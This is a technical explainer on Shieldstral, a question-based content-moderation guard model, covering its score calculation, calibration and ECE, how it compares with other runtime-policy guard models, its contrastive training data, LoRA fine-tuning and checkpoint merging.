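*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two other guard models for text and images. One has 2 billion parameters and gives its verdict in a single pass, while the other has 3 billion and reasons first, typically for about 100 tokens. The single-pass model was about 150 times faster. Its average F1 was slightly higher on responses (77.3 against 76.6 per cent) and lower on prompts (75.9 against 78.7). Na's single-pass model uses a separate scoring layer instead of the tokens "yes" and "no", so these figures don't carry over directly to Shieldstral, but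 both models save time by giving a verdict without reasoning first.

Software for running language models can often reuse earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. In Shieldstral's format the document comes last, so the software can reuse its work on the instruction and question when an operator asks the same question about many documents. When the question changes, the model has to process the document again, so checking long documents against 20 rules could take a lot of computation.

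A one-token answer gives no reason. A score of 0.798 for threats doesn't show which words the model took as a threat, or whether it misread a joke. A moderator who has to explain a decision to a user has only the question and a number. The operator could remove one sentence at a time and see which removal lowers the score most, but this requires one call per sentence. Lek and colleagues do something similar with single words in their own guard model.

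But written reasons may be less informative than they look. When Na had the reasoning model write its reasoning again, the verdict changed in only 2.5 per cent of text cases and 7.8 per cent of image cases. The length of the reasoning was also almost unrelated to whether the verdict was correct. So the verdict may often have been fixed before the model wrote any reasons.

### When neither answer turns up

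The score formula uses the logits of both answers, which the model always produces. But Mistral's example code looks for the answers only among the 20 most probable tokens. In the version for vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, a missing answer gets a log probability of −10. If both answers are missing, the score is therefore exactly 0.5, and the code doesn't flag the content because it flags only scores above 0.5.

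This should be very rare, because Mistral trained the model to answer only "yes" or "no". It might happen if an operator changes the system message or sends badly garbled input. But a safety filter should not let content through because it failed to get an answer, and a score of 0.5 looks like an ordinary borderline case in the logs.

The code for Transformers, another common software library, has a different problem. Its default value is minus one billion, so both exponentials round to zero and the program stops with a division error, which is at least easy to notice. An operator can avoid both problems by checking for missing answers and sending the affected content to a person. The method in the technical report has neither problem because it reads the two logits directly.

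### Is the score calibrated?

Mistral describes Shieldstral's score as "calibrated" in its announcement. This is a stronger claim than calling the score continuous, which only means that it can take any value between 0 and 1. A calibrated score matches how often the answer is really "yes", so about 80 per cent of documents that score about 0.8 should break the rule.

The technical report contains no measurement of calibration. It gives F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and, for some tests, accuracy, precision and recall, none of which can show whether the scores are calibrated. For example, tripling every logit difference would raise the score for threats in the earlier example from 0.798 to 0.984, and the score for the scary story from 0.531 to 0.592. Every document would stay on the same side of 0.5, so F1 would not change, but the scores could not be calibrated both before and after.

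Calibration matters to an operator who wants to set a threshold by weighing the two kinds of mistake. If the score is a true probability, the expected cost is lowest when

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. If the score is uncalibrated, this threshold could be far off, and the operator would have to find a good one by trying several on labelled examples.

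To test calibration, people label a sample of documents, and the tester groups the documents by the model's confidence. Confidence here means the probability of the answer that the model favours, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90 per cent confidence in "no". The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of documents in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

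Suppose 80 per cent of the documents have an average confidence of 0.95, and the model classifies 90 per cent of them correctly. The other 20 per cent have an average confidence of 0.65, and the model classifies half of them correctly. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.

Existing guard models are often overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) was an early audit of nine of them. More recently, Lek and colleagues measured 12 guard models and their own, LLaDA-Guard, on seven public datasets. The table gives some of the averages from that study. The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on how well a model ranks the content.

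| Model | Area under the curve | F1 at 0.5 (per cent) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.927 | 84.9 | 0.088 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.873 | 78.1 | 0.095 |
| WildGuard | 0.927 | 84.8 | 0.109 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.877 | 74.6 | 0.119 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.841 | 75.8 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 82.8 | 0.138 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.773 | 35.3 | 0.198 |

Qwen3Guard ranks content best but is worse calibrated than most of the others in the table. The two ShieldGemma models show how much calibration can matter. On BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot responses, they rank content equally well, with an area of 0.868 each. But at a threshold of 0.5, the larger model has an F1 of 68.8 per cent and the smaller one only 25.2 per cent. The smaller model's scores are probably too low in general, so a lower threshold would remove much of the difference.

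Calibration also varies between datasets. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 0.032 on one set of responses and 0.269 on OpenAI's moderation set. This is a particular problem for Shieldstral because every new policy question is in effect a new classification task. Good calibration on questions about violence would not guarantee it on questions about investment advice.

Like F1, calibration depends on the share of violations in the traffic. Suppose 80 per cent of documents that score 0.8 break the rule in a test set where half of all documents do. If only 1 per cent of documents in live traffic break the rule, and the documents otherwise resemble those in the test set, then only about 4 per cent of those that score 0.8 break it. The share of violations in Mistral's training data was also artificial, because the data contained extra copies of "yes" examples.

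Poor calibration is often easy to repair. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes the standard method, temperature scaling, which divides the logit difference by a number T before applying the logistic function. The tester picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. With a T of 3, for example, a score of 0.986 becomes about 0.81.

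*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models that had to decide whether to flag content. All six were overconfident, and the best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the order of the scores or any verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. It can change verdicts at other thresholds. With a T of 3, the threat that scored 0.798 would score 0.61 and fall below a threshold of 0.7. Temperature scaling can't correct scores that are all too low, as ShieldGemma 2B's seem to be. To compensate, the operator has to add a constant to the logit difference or move the threshold.

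Hu also tested four guard models, which were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.205. But a well-calibrated model can still be a poor filter. Two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B, missed 34.5 and 50.2 per cent of the harmful items.

Some uses of the score don't need calibration. Mistral suggests ranking content by confidence, for instance to send the least certain cases to human moderators, which depends only on the order of the scores. In Hu's tests, handing over the least certain half of the items cut Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest from 17.3 to 8.4 per cent. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate on the rest was still 24.7 per cent, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

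Neither Hu nor Lek and colleagues tested Shieldstral, so no published figures support Mistral's claim that its score is calibrated. An operator who wants to treat the score as a probability should label a few hundred documents from its own traffic for each important question and compare the scores with the labels.

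## Other guard models that take a policy at runtime

Google's ShieldGemma already accepted a written rule and returned the probability of "yes" in July 2024, two years before Shieldstral. At least six other designs now let the operator supply a policy at runtime. They differ mainly in how much policy fits into one call and whether the model reasons before it answers.

### ShieldGemma and what Shieldstral changes

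Google built ShieldGemma on its general-purpose model Gemma 2, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Zeng, Liu, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, print the prompt. It contains the user's message, one safety principle (such as a ban on content that promotes hate based on race or religion) and the question of whether the message violates that principle. The model has to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". If L_yes and L_no are the log-likelihoods of these two tokens, the score is

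score = (exp(L_yes / T) + α) / (exp(L_yes / T) + exp(L_no / T) + 2α)

T is a temperature, as in temperature scaling, and a positive α pulls the score towards 0.5. Google's tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which gives Shieldstral's formula.

For OpenAI's moderation test set, Zeng and colleagues replaced their own principles with OpenAI's harm definitions, ran the model once for each definition and kept the highest score. The 9-billion-parameter version reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.907, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's service. Zeng and colleagues' categories overlap a great deal with OpenAI's, as Llama Guard's did in its test on the same data, but the result shows that the basic method worked in 2024.

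The biggest change in Shieldstral is the training data. ShieldGemma learned from 10,500 labelled examples, plus copies with the identity terms swapped, and its principles covered only six types of harm. A model trained this way has little reason to read a principle closely, because it only needs to recognise which of the six it is looking at. Mistral used about 54 million examples with a far greater variety of questions, and often paired the same content with several questions that have different answers. (The total includes many reworded copies, so the difference in actual content is smaller than these numbers suggest.)

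Shieldstral also handles images and text in one model. The original ShieldGemma takes only text, and Google's later ShieldGemma 2 takes only images.

The last change is the separate field for strictness. If operators find ShieldGemma too cautious, Google advises them to adjust the threshold. Shieldstral's operators can also ask for a lenient standard in the Instruct field. However, according to *Shieldstral*, Mistral chose the strictness wording for each training dataset based on its subject: strict for jailbreak attempts, moderate for hate speech, and lenient for response quality. The model may therefore have learned to associate each wording with a subject as well as a level of caution.

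### From one criterion to a whole policy

IBM's Granite Guardian, also from 2024, closely resembles Shieldstral. It answers "Yes" or "No", and the operator can set a threshold on the probability of risk. Its built-in criteria go beyond harmful content to include others, such as whether a chatbot's answer agrees with the documents it retrieved. *Granite Guardian* (2024) already lets operators define their own risks, but warns that these "require testing".

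Granite Guardian 4.1 has 8 billion parameters and puts more emphasis on the option to supply custom criteria, now called "Bring Your Own Criteria". According to *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page from Ollama, which makes a program for running models locally, the model can return either a quick yes-or-no score or a full written chain of reasoning. It supports only English.

Reversed questions cause the same problem in Granite Guardian as in Shieldstral. IBM's example code for version 3.3 treats "yes" as the risky answer, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *GraniteGuardian* tells developers to phrase their criteria as violations. With a criterion such as "the answer is polite", the software would flag polite answers.

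OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a whole written policy and reasons about how the policy applies to the content before giving a verdict. Calvi and colleagues think this reasoning helps with unfamiliar rules because the model can break a new rule down into more familiar ones. The model accepts only text, and the version Mistral tested has 20 billion parameters.

DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, reads a list of rules and a conversation, and returns a pass or a fail for the whole list. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, give the example of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, a problem that the usual lists of harms don't cover. DynaGuard's training policies contained between 1 and 103 rules, with a median of four. Many of the rules have nothing to do with safety, such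 as a ban on discounts or a requirement to end every conversation with a link to a customer survey.

A single call to DynaGuard can replace dozens of calls to Shieldstral, but judging many rules at once is harder. Hoover and colleagues found that general-purpose models judge best one rule at a time, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o check each rule separately when labeling their training data. This supports Mistral's advice to ask about one rule per question, at least where accuracy matters more than the number of calls.

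### Built-in categories that operators can edit

Three models from 2026 combine a default list with runtime rules, so an operator who supplies no policy still gets a working filter.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety has 4 billion parameters and judges a user's prompt, one image and the assistant's response together. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a template with 24 default categories. The operator can replace them with a free-text policy or a different list of categories, but not both. The model labels the prompt and the response separately as safe or unsafe, and can name the violated categories. Reasoning is off unless the operator switches it on.

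YuFeng-XGuard, from Alibaba, has 28 built-in categories. The operator can add new ones, or widen or narrow existing ones, by describing the change in the prompt. The model learned the detailed definitions of the built-in categories in training and the prompt lists only their names, so an operator who narrows the category for medical advice, for example, is editing a definition that the prompt doesn't show.

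The first token of YuFeng-XGuard's output identifies a category, and the token's probability serves as a confidence score, so the operator can set a different threshold for each category. The model can then write an explanation. According to *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the full model has 8 billion parameters. There is also a version with 0.6 billion, but Alibaba didn't train it on runtime rules.

SingGuard, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, comes in sizes of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It takes text and images, along with a list of active rules. *SingGuard* (Bai, He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a default list of more than 80 types of risk, which the operator can use in full, cut down, rewrite or extend. The model outputs a verdict and the title of the rule the content broke. For long lists, SingGuard can check the rules in parallel and process the content only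 once, while Shieldstral has to process it again for each question.

| Model | Form of the policy | Rules per call | Output | Reasons | Images | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | A written principle | One | Score | No | No | 2, 9 or 27 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | A built-in or custom criterion | One | Score or label | Optional | No | 8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | A written policy | One or several | Label | Yes, before the verdict | No | 20 |
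| DynaGuard | A list of rules | 1 to about 100 | Pass or fail | Optional | No | 1.7, 4 or 8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Default categories, or a custom policy or list | 24 by default | Labels and categories | Optional | One | 4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Default categories with edits | 28, plus any new ones | Category with a probability | Optional, after the verdict | No | 8 |
| SingGuard | A list of named rules | One or many | Label and broken rule | Optional | Yes | 2, 4 or 8 |
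| Shieldstral | A yes-or-no question | One | Score | No | Yes | 3 |

Shieldstral's individual features all have precedents. Nemotron 3.5, which Mistral used as a baseline, already combined images, text and custom policies in a small model. DynaGuard and SingGuard both have versions smaller than Shieldstral. But Shieldstral is the only adaptive model in Mistral's comparison that takes both images and text and returns a score. It is also unusually simple because it uses a single question and has no built-in list of rules, so its operator doesn't have to work out how a new rule interacts with 28 existing ones.

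### Reasoning or a single token

Reasoning before the verdict is slow, but it might help a model apply an unfamiliar rule more accurately. Several developers have each tested a model with and without reasoning on policies supplied at runtime. The table gives F1 in per cent, except for SingGuard, where it gives accuracy.

| Model | Test | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | New rules for an online shop | 49 | 92 |
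| Qwen3-32B | New rules for an online shop | 81 | 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | Widened or narrowed categories | 7 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | Widened or narrowed categories | 66 | 77 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Lists of business rules | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Average of two custom-policy tests | 85 | 85 |
| SingGuard | Added and removed rules | 71.95 | 74.15 |

The two Qwen3 models are general-purpose models without guard training, and reasoning improved their results enormously, especially for the smaller one. It made little difference for the other three, which had already been trained on changing policies. YuFeng-XGuard, which gives its verdict first, scored 91 per cent on the shop rules and 75 per cent on the altered categories, about as well as Qwen3-8B with reasoning. Training on many different rules seems to provide much of the benefit that a model without such training gets from reasoning. This is good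 evidence for Mistral's general approach, though Alibaba designed both of the tests that show the largest gains, and its guard model may have been trained on similar rules.

The effect of reasoning on Nemotron 3.5 showed large differences between policies, which an average can hide. Reasoning raised the model's F1 from 72 to 83 per cent in a scenario about video games, but lowered it from 86 to 73 per cent in one about film. It also helped with tax rules but hurt with general safety rules. Singh and colleagues therefore present reasoning as an aid to auditing rather than a more accurate mode. Operators who want to use it for accuracy should test it on each policy separately.

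NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 can answer without reasoning first, and did so in 33 milliseconds on average for custom policies on text. This weakens a comparison in Mistral's technical report, which groups it with gpt-oss-safeguard as a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. Mistral ran it that way in its test of custom categories. Answering in a single token gives Shieldstral a clear advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard but a much smaller one over Nemotron 3.5.

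Reasoning makes SingGuard much slower. Its fast mode took 0.43 seconds per item, while its slow mode, which reasons, took 7.28 seconds, about 17 times as long, for a gain of 2.2 percentage points in following changed rules. Its hybrid mode reasons only when the first verdict is uncertain. The model produces "safe" or "unsafe", and the software compares the probabilities of these two tokens, much as Shieldstral's score does with "yes" and "no". If the more probable token's share is above a set level, the model stops there. Otherwise it reasons through the rules and gives a second verdict. The hybrid mode took 0.67 seconds on average and scored 73.83 per cent on following changed rules, which is most of the slow mode's gain for a small part of the extra time.

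Shieldstral's operators could build something similar from two models. Shieldstral would score everything, and documents with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, say, would go to a slower model that reasons. If Shieldstral takes a time t₁ per document, the slower model takes t₂, and a share f of the documents falls in the middle band, the average time is

t₁ + f × t₂

With invented times of 0.05 and 5 seconds and a share of 5 per cent, this comes to 0.3 seconds. The arrangement can correct Shieldstral's mistakes only when its score is middling. It would miss a violation that Shieldstral scored at 0.02, and unfamiliar rules may produce more of these confident mistakes.

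Apart from any effect on accuracy, a guard model's written reasons can help another model correct its answers. Hoover and colleagues had an older Mistral model, Ministral 8B, answer prompts that contained exact instructions about form and content. When DynaGuard found that an answer broke an instruction, it explained how, and Ministral tried again. The share of correct answers rose from 57.3 to 63.8 per cent. With three guard models that had learned fixed harm categories, the share stayed the same or fell slightly. Shieldstral could detect a broken instruction, but the other model would receive only a score and the question that triggered it, without an explanation of what to fix.

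However, as with the reasoning model in Na's study, the reasons a guard model gives may not be the real basis of its verdict. Bai and colleagues noticed that once SingGuard had produced its first "safe" or "unsafe", the reasoning that followed could just justify it. They changed the training so that this first token received no reward or penalty of its own, which gave the model more freedom to correct itself later. YuFeng-XGuard's explanations can't change its verdict, because the verdict comes first. They may still help a moderator spot a misreading, but a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

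### Seven times the size

In its announcement, Mistral says in one place that Shieldstral "outperforms" models up to seven times its size and in another that it "matches" them. The Decoder gives the figure as three times. Only one model in the comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, is about seven times as large, and only if Shieldstral is counted as 3 billion parameters (20 divided by 3 is about 6.7). If Shieldstral has 3.8 billion, as Mistral's documentation states, the ratio is about five. The next largest model, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard have the same average F1 on Mistral's text benchmarks, 84.9 per cent, so "matches" is the accurate word.

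Because gpt-oss-safeguard is a mixture-of-experts model, its total number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Many of the parameters belong to separate blocks called experts, and only a few experts process each token. All the parameters take up memory, but only the active ones are used in the calculation. OpenAI's 20-billion model is usually listed with about 3.6 billion active parameters per token, out of roughly 21 billion. Mistral lists all of Shieldstral's 3.8 billion parameters as active, so the two models do about the same amount of calculation per token.

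Suppose that both models read 1,000 tokens and gpt-oss-safeguard then writes 300 tokens of reasoning. The amount of calculation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of active parameters:

Shieldstral: 1,000 × 3.8 billion = 3.8 trillion

gpt-oss-safeguard: 1,300 × 3.6 billion = 4.7 trillion

The larger model does only about 23 per cent more calculation than Shieldstral, but it needs about 300 passes in sequence where Shieldstral needs one, and the user has to wait for all of them. Most of Shieldstral's speed advantage over this model therefore comes from skipping the reasoning, not from being smaller. The difference in total capacity is smaller than the difference in delay, because a busy server can process many requests at the same time. Mistral ran gpt-oss-safeguard at its highest reasoning setting, and a lower one would presumably have narrowed the time gap,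 perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

A larger model still needs more memory. At 16 bits per parameter, 21 billion parameters take up about 42 gigabytes, compared with roughly 8 for Shieldstral, though compression can shrink both.

### Accepting a policy and following it

Mistral labels a model "adaptive" based on what its developer designed it to accept. A model can accept any policy text and still judge by the categories it learned in training. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma allow custom rules, but when Hoover and colleagues tested them on policies written for businesses, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1 per cent and ShieldGemma 38.2 per cent. DynaGuard's largest model reached 73.1 per cent.

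The test was hard for the older models because half of its policies had ten or more rules. Llama Guard 3 received each policy through one custom category called "Policy Violations", and ShieldGemma had been trained on only one short principle at a time. ShieldGemma would probably have done better with one call per rule. But an operator who pasted a long policy into either model would have gotten bad verdicts without any error message.

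Bai and colleagues attribute such failures to a shortcut. If a certain kind of content always has the same label in training, the model can learn to predict the label from the content and ignore the policy. They tested this with 2,000 items in four equal groups. The active rules required the usual verdict on the content in two groups and the opposite verdict in the other two. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for SingGuard's slow mode and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model for text and images.

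| Usual verdict | Verdict under the active rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0 | 57.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B rarely flagged harmless content without a reason, but it missed most violations when a new rule banned something normally acceptable. SingGuard caught more of them, though it still missed 43 per cent. It improved only in the two groups where the correct answer was "unsafe", and did slightly worse in the two where it was "safe". Part of the improvement may come from flagging content more readily rather than following the rules more closely. The gains were much larger than the losses, so SingGuard's overall accuracy still improved.

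Shieldstral has no category list in its output, but it could take a similar shortcut. Most of its training questions are about harm, so it might answer "yes" to an unfamiliar question because the document is harmful in some other way, or "no" because the document looks harmless. An operator can check for this by asking different questions about the same document. The bank's reply about share funds and government bonds should score high for "Does this reply recommend a particular investment?" and low for "Does this reply recommend a particular medicine?", and the scores should be reversed for a reply that recommends a medicine.

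## How the model learns to answer new questions

Mistral uses training data to keep Shieldstral from ignoring the rule it is given and judging content by the label that content usually gets. Each example has an instruction, a question, a document and the correct answer. Mistral built part of the data so that the document alone isn't enough to determine the answer.

| Source of the examples | Number (millions) | Share (per cent) |
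|---|---|---|
| Public text datasets | 45.2 | 84 |
| Text generated by a language model | 4.4 | 8 |
| Images | 4.5 | 8 |
| Total | 54.1 | 100 |

### From labels to questions

Some public safety datasets label each message as safe or unsafe, while others assign it one or more categories from a long list. Mistral wrote a separate routine for each dataset to convert its labels into questions and answers. The table uses invented items to show how this could work.

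| Document | Label in the dataset | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're pathetic and everyone here knows it." | Harassment ticked | Does this message harass someone? | Yes |
| The same message | Sexual content not ticked | Does this message contain sexual content? | No |
| A request for help with following a neighbour in secret | Unsafe | Is this prompt unsafe? | Yes |
| A chatbot's reply that it can't help with that | Refusal | Does the assistant refuse the request? | Yes |

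After the conversion, it no longer matters that one dataset has six categories and another has 14, because the model never chooses from a list. But datasets can still set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, so two of them can give opposite answers to "Is this prompt unsafe?" for very similar prompts, as Qwen3Guard's results on ToxicChat and Aegis suggest. If nothing in the request distinguished the two datasets, the model could at best learn a score somewhere in between.

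Mistral matches the strictness wording in the Instruct field to each example's source dataset, so the model can learn that a borderline prompt tends to get a "yes" under a strict instruction and a "no" under a lenient one. Mistral can therefore train on datasets whose labels would otherwise conflict.

It's a weak way to teach strictness itself, though. The clearest way would be to show the model the same question about the same document twice, with the answer "yes" under a strict instruction and "no" under a lenient one. For the generated examples, Mistral instead picks the instruction at random from a set of wordings, so the instruction can't help the model predict the answer.

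Mistral also varies the wording of the questions. According to *Shieldstral*, each of the 11 top-level harm categories has five question templates for prompts and five for responses, for a total of 110. The software picks a template at random each time an example comes up, so the same text appears with differently worded questions. The instructions and the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's also vary.

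If the question about harassment always had the same wording, the model could treat the whole sentence as a code, like the "O3" in Llama Guard's output, and never learn what its words mean. Using ten wordings makes this harder, but a model with billions of parameters can still easily memorise 110 sentences. The generated data is far more varied because a language model writes new questions for each text.

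### One text, two questions

Mistral also introduces its central idea in the generated data. In an example from *Shieldstral*, someone praises a plan to wait until the victims are asleep and "set the whole place on fire". Mistral pairs this message with a question about whether it encourages or glorifies physical violence. The correct answer is "yes", since the fire would burn the victims.

The same message then appears with a question about a closely related harm that it doesn't contain. For example, the question could be "Does this text encourage kidnapping?" The answer would be "no" because the plan is to burn the victims, not abduct them, even though the message is still just as vicious.

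Two examples like these form a contrastive pair. They differ only in the question or only in the content, and have opposite answers. In Mistral's generated training data, the content stays the same and the question changes. (Its test of unfamiliar rules does the reverse.)

The training loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, shows why such pairs are useful. For each example it is

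loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose that a model has learned only to recognise harmful text, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1 for anything harmful. On the question about violence its loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. On the question about kidnapping it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The table compares this model with two others.

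| Model | Loss on the violence question | Loss on the kidnapping question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises harm but ignores the question | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Gives both answers a probability of 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reads the question and is 90 per cent sure of the right answer | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A model that confidently detects harm but ignores the question does worse than one that guesses, so training pushes the model away from this shortcut. Answering from the question alone also fails, as long as each category is the violated rule in some pairs and the neighbouring rule in others.

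Llama Guard's training used an early version of this idea by deleting categories from some examples, but those categories all came from a list of six. Mistral's pairs require the model to tell two similar harms apart when both questions are freely worded.

### Writing the pairs

The generated examples are harmless texts that a language model has rewritten. For each one, the model receives a category to violate and a neighbouring category to avoid, and returns the new text with one question about each category. For responses, it rewrites only the assistant's reply and keeps the user's prompt. The guard model therefore also trains on harmful replies to harmless prompts, which should help it judge a reply separately from the prompt.

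In a simpler type of rewrite, the language model chooses any kind of harm that fits the text, instead of breaking a particular rule, and writes a broad question about whether the rewritten text is safe. These examples train Shieldstral on questions like "Is this content unsafe?"

The rewritten text stays in the language of the original, but the questions are always in English, so the generated data contains no policy questions in, say, French. The model may still answer a French question correctly, since the underlying Ministral model can handle French, but it is safer to write the question in English and leave the document untranslated.

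All of these texts were harmless until a language model made them harmful, so they may differ from what people write when they mean to threaten or deceive someone. Real abuse is often misspelled, vague or full of references that only the victim understands. The public datasets include messages from real users, which is one reason for Mistral to keep them as most of the training data.

### A tree of 73 harms

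Mistral arranged harms in a tree to decide which ones are neighbours. The tree has 11 top-level categories, which divide into subcategories and then into 73 lowest-level categories. Hate, discrimination and harassment has 15 of these, crime has 13, and privacy has only two. These differences reflect how finely earlier developers chose to divide each area, because Mistral built the tree by combining existing taxonomies.

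A text that breaks a narrow rule also breaks the broader rules above it. The arson message counts as physical violence, so it also falls under the subcategory above that and the top-level category of violence and physical harm. Mistral therefore creates more "yes" examples from the same rewrite, one for each level. The model learns that the right answer can change with the breadth of the question. For the arson message, the answer is "no" for kidnapping but "yes" for physical violence and for violence of any kind.

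The extra examples take almost no compute to produce, because they don't require another call to the language model. But they weaken the training signal from the contrastive pairs. With three levels, each rewrite produces three "yes" examples and one "no". The harm detector from the table above, which ignores the question, would now have an average loss of about 0.65, slightly better than guessing. This may be one reason the version of Shieldstral trained on the generated data answered "yes" too often in Mistral's tests, before Mistral merged it with other versions.

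Another weakness of the tree is that some categories overlap, because it combines other people's lists. Its lowest-level categories include both "Sexual Content" and "Sexual Explicit", and its section on hate lists harassment, insults and toxicity separately. But a sexually explicit text almost always has sexual content, and a vicious insult is almost always toxic. If the software picks two such categories as neighbours, the answer "no" will often be wrong, and the pair would teach the model to make distinctions that don't exist. Mistral avoided such overlaps in the separate taxonomy it designed for testing.

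Most neighbours are more useful than that. The health section, for instance, separates suicide and self-harm from messages by people who need support. An operator may want to block messages that encourage suicide but send a desperate user to a helpline, so the model should be able to distinguish the two.

### Too many "no" answers and too many wrong ones

Converting public datasets into yes-or-no questions produces many more "no" answers than "yes" answers. If a dataset has ten harm categories and a message fits one, the message can supply one "yes" example and nine "no" examples. Harmless messages supply only "no" examples, except when a question is reversed. A model trained on this data could get a low loss by almost always answering "no".

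Mistral corrects for this by repeating "yes" examples. Each repetition can use a new question wording and a new instruction, which makes the examples a little harder for the model to memorise. But the copies add no new content, so a rare harm with 500 examples still has only 500 different documents after each has appeared 20 times.

Discarding text examples whose labels don't match another language model's removes obvious labelling mistakes, but it also biases the data toward that model's judgements. If the model regularly misclassifies dark humour as a threat, the filter will remove correctly labelled jokes from the training set, and Shieldstral will have fewer examples from which to learn the difference.

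The filter probably also removes some real borderline cases, where labels from people and models disagree most. Shieldstral has no "controversial" label like Qwen3Guard's, so it can indicate uncertainty only through a middling score. Removing borderline cases leaves fewer examples to train it to produce such scores.

Mistral warns in the model card that both the public and the generated data still contain some bias and wrong labels, despite being filtered and checked with more than one model.

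### Teaching the same skill with images

Mistral could not create harmful images by having a language model rewrite harmless ones, and public collections of unsafe images are few, small and narrow in scope. Mistral therefore kept the images unchanged and varied the questions.

According to *Shieldstral*, a language model wrote about 2,000 question wordings for 14 categories of image, which cover sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity. About 600 of the wordings are reversed, so that "yes" means the image is safe. For an ordinary photograph of a dog in a park, the answer to "Does this image show violence?" is "no", and the answer to "Is this image safe from violence?" is "yes". Because of the reversed wordings, the model being trained can't simply connect "yes" with unpleasant pictures.

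The dog could come from one of the general-purpose collections that Mistral added to make up for the shortage of moderation data. Researchers built these to train models to name or locate objects, so they contain huge numbers of everyday pictures. They serve mainly as examples of harmless content. Some also come with questions unrelated to moderation, presumably about what the picture shows.

The everyday pictures are easy to tell apart from violent or pornographic ones, so they teach the model little about fine distinctions. Mistral therefore also used harder "no" examples, in which a language model pairs an image with a question about a similar category that the image narrowly fails to match. A photograph of a rifle on a table, for example, might appear with a question about whether someone is being injured. As in the arson example, the model has to distinguish between kinds of dangerous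 content.

A reranker for images and text then scored every combination of image and question to find labels that looked wrong, either because the original dataset had a mistake or because the language model had written a question that didn't fit. Rerankers are models used in search engines, and Shieldstral shares their request format. Mistral filtered "no" examples more strictly than violations because it had many more of them. To use invented numbers, it might discard a "no" example if the reranker gave it a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, but keep a violation unless that chance was above 60 per cent. This keeps more of the rare violations, but a larger share of them have wrong labels.

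### Changing a small part of the model

Mistral trained the model with a standard method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W as it is and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, it contains about 9.4 million weights. With a rank of 16 (chosen here for illustration), B has 3,072 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 3,072 columns. Together they have 98,304 weights, so training adjusts only about 1 per cent as many numbers. However, this restricts the correction, because each of its rows has to be a combination of the 16 rows of A.

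LoRA saves memory and computation during training. Afterwards, its correction can be added to W once, so the finished model is no slower than the original. When Mistral compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, each was slightly better on one of two validation sets.

Mistral applied LoRA only to the language part of the model, so the Pixtral image encoder presumably stayed the same, and Shieldstral learned to answer new questions using what the encoder already detects. If the encoder misses a small detail in a picture, such as a symbol on a jacket, the rest of the model can't take that detail into account.

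### Merging three checkpoints

Shieldstral's final weights are a mixture of three checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) from more than one training run.

| Checkpoint | Training | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Public and generated | The full training data | 0.6 |
| Public only | The same data without the generated text | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | Mistral's general training for following instructions, with no guard training | 0.1 |

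The first checkpoint is better at telling similar harms apart, but the generated text made its judgments agree slightly less with public benchmarks. The second agrees more with those benchmarks but is worse at fine distinctions. The third adds a general ability to follow instructions. In Mistral's tests, the mixture handled fine distinctions better than either of the two guard checkpoints and regained most of the performance lost on a standard benchmark because of the generated data.

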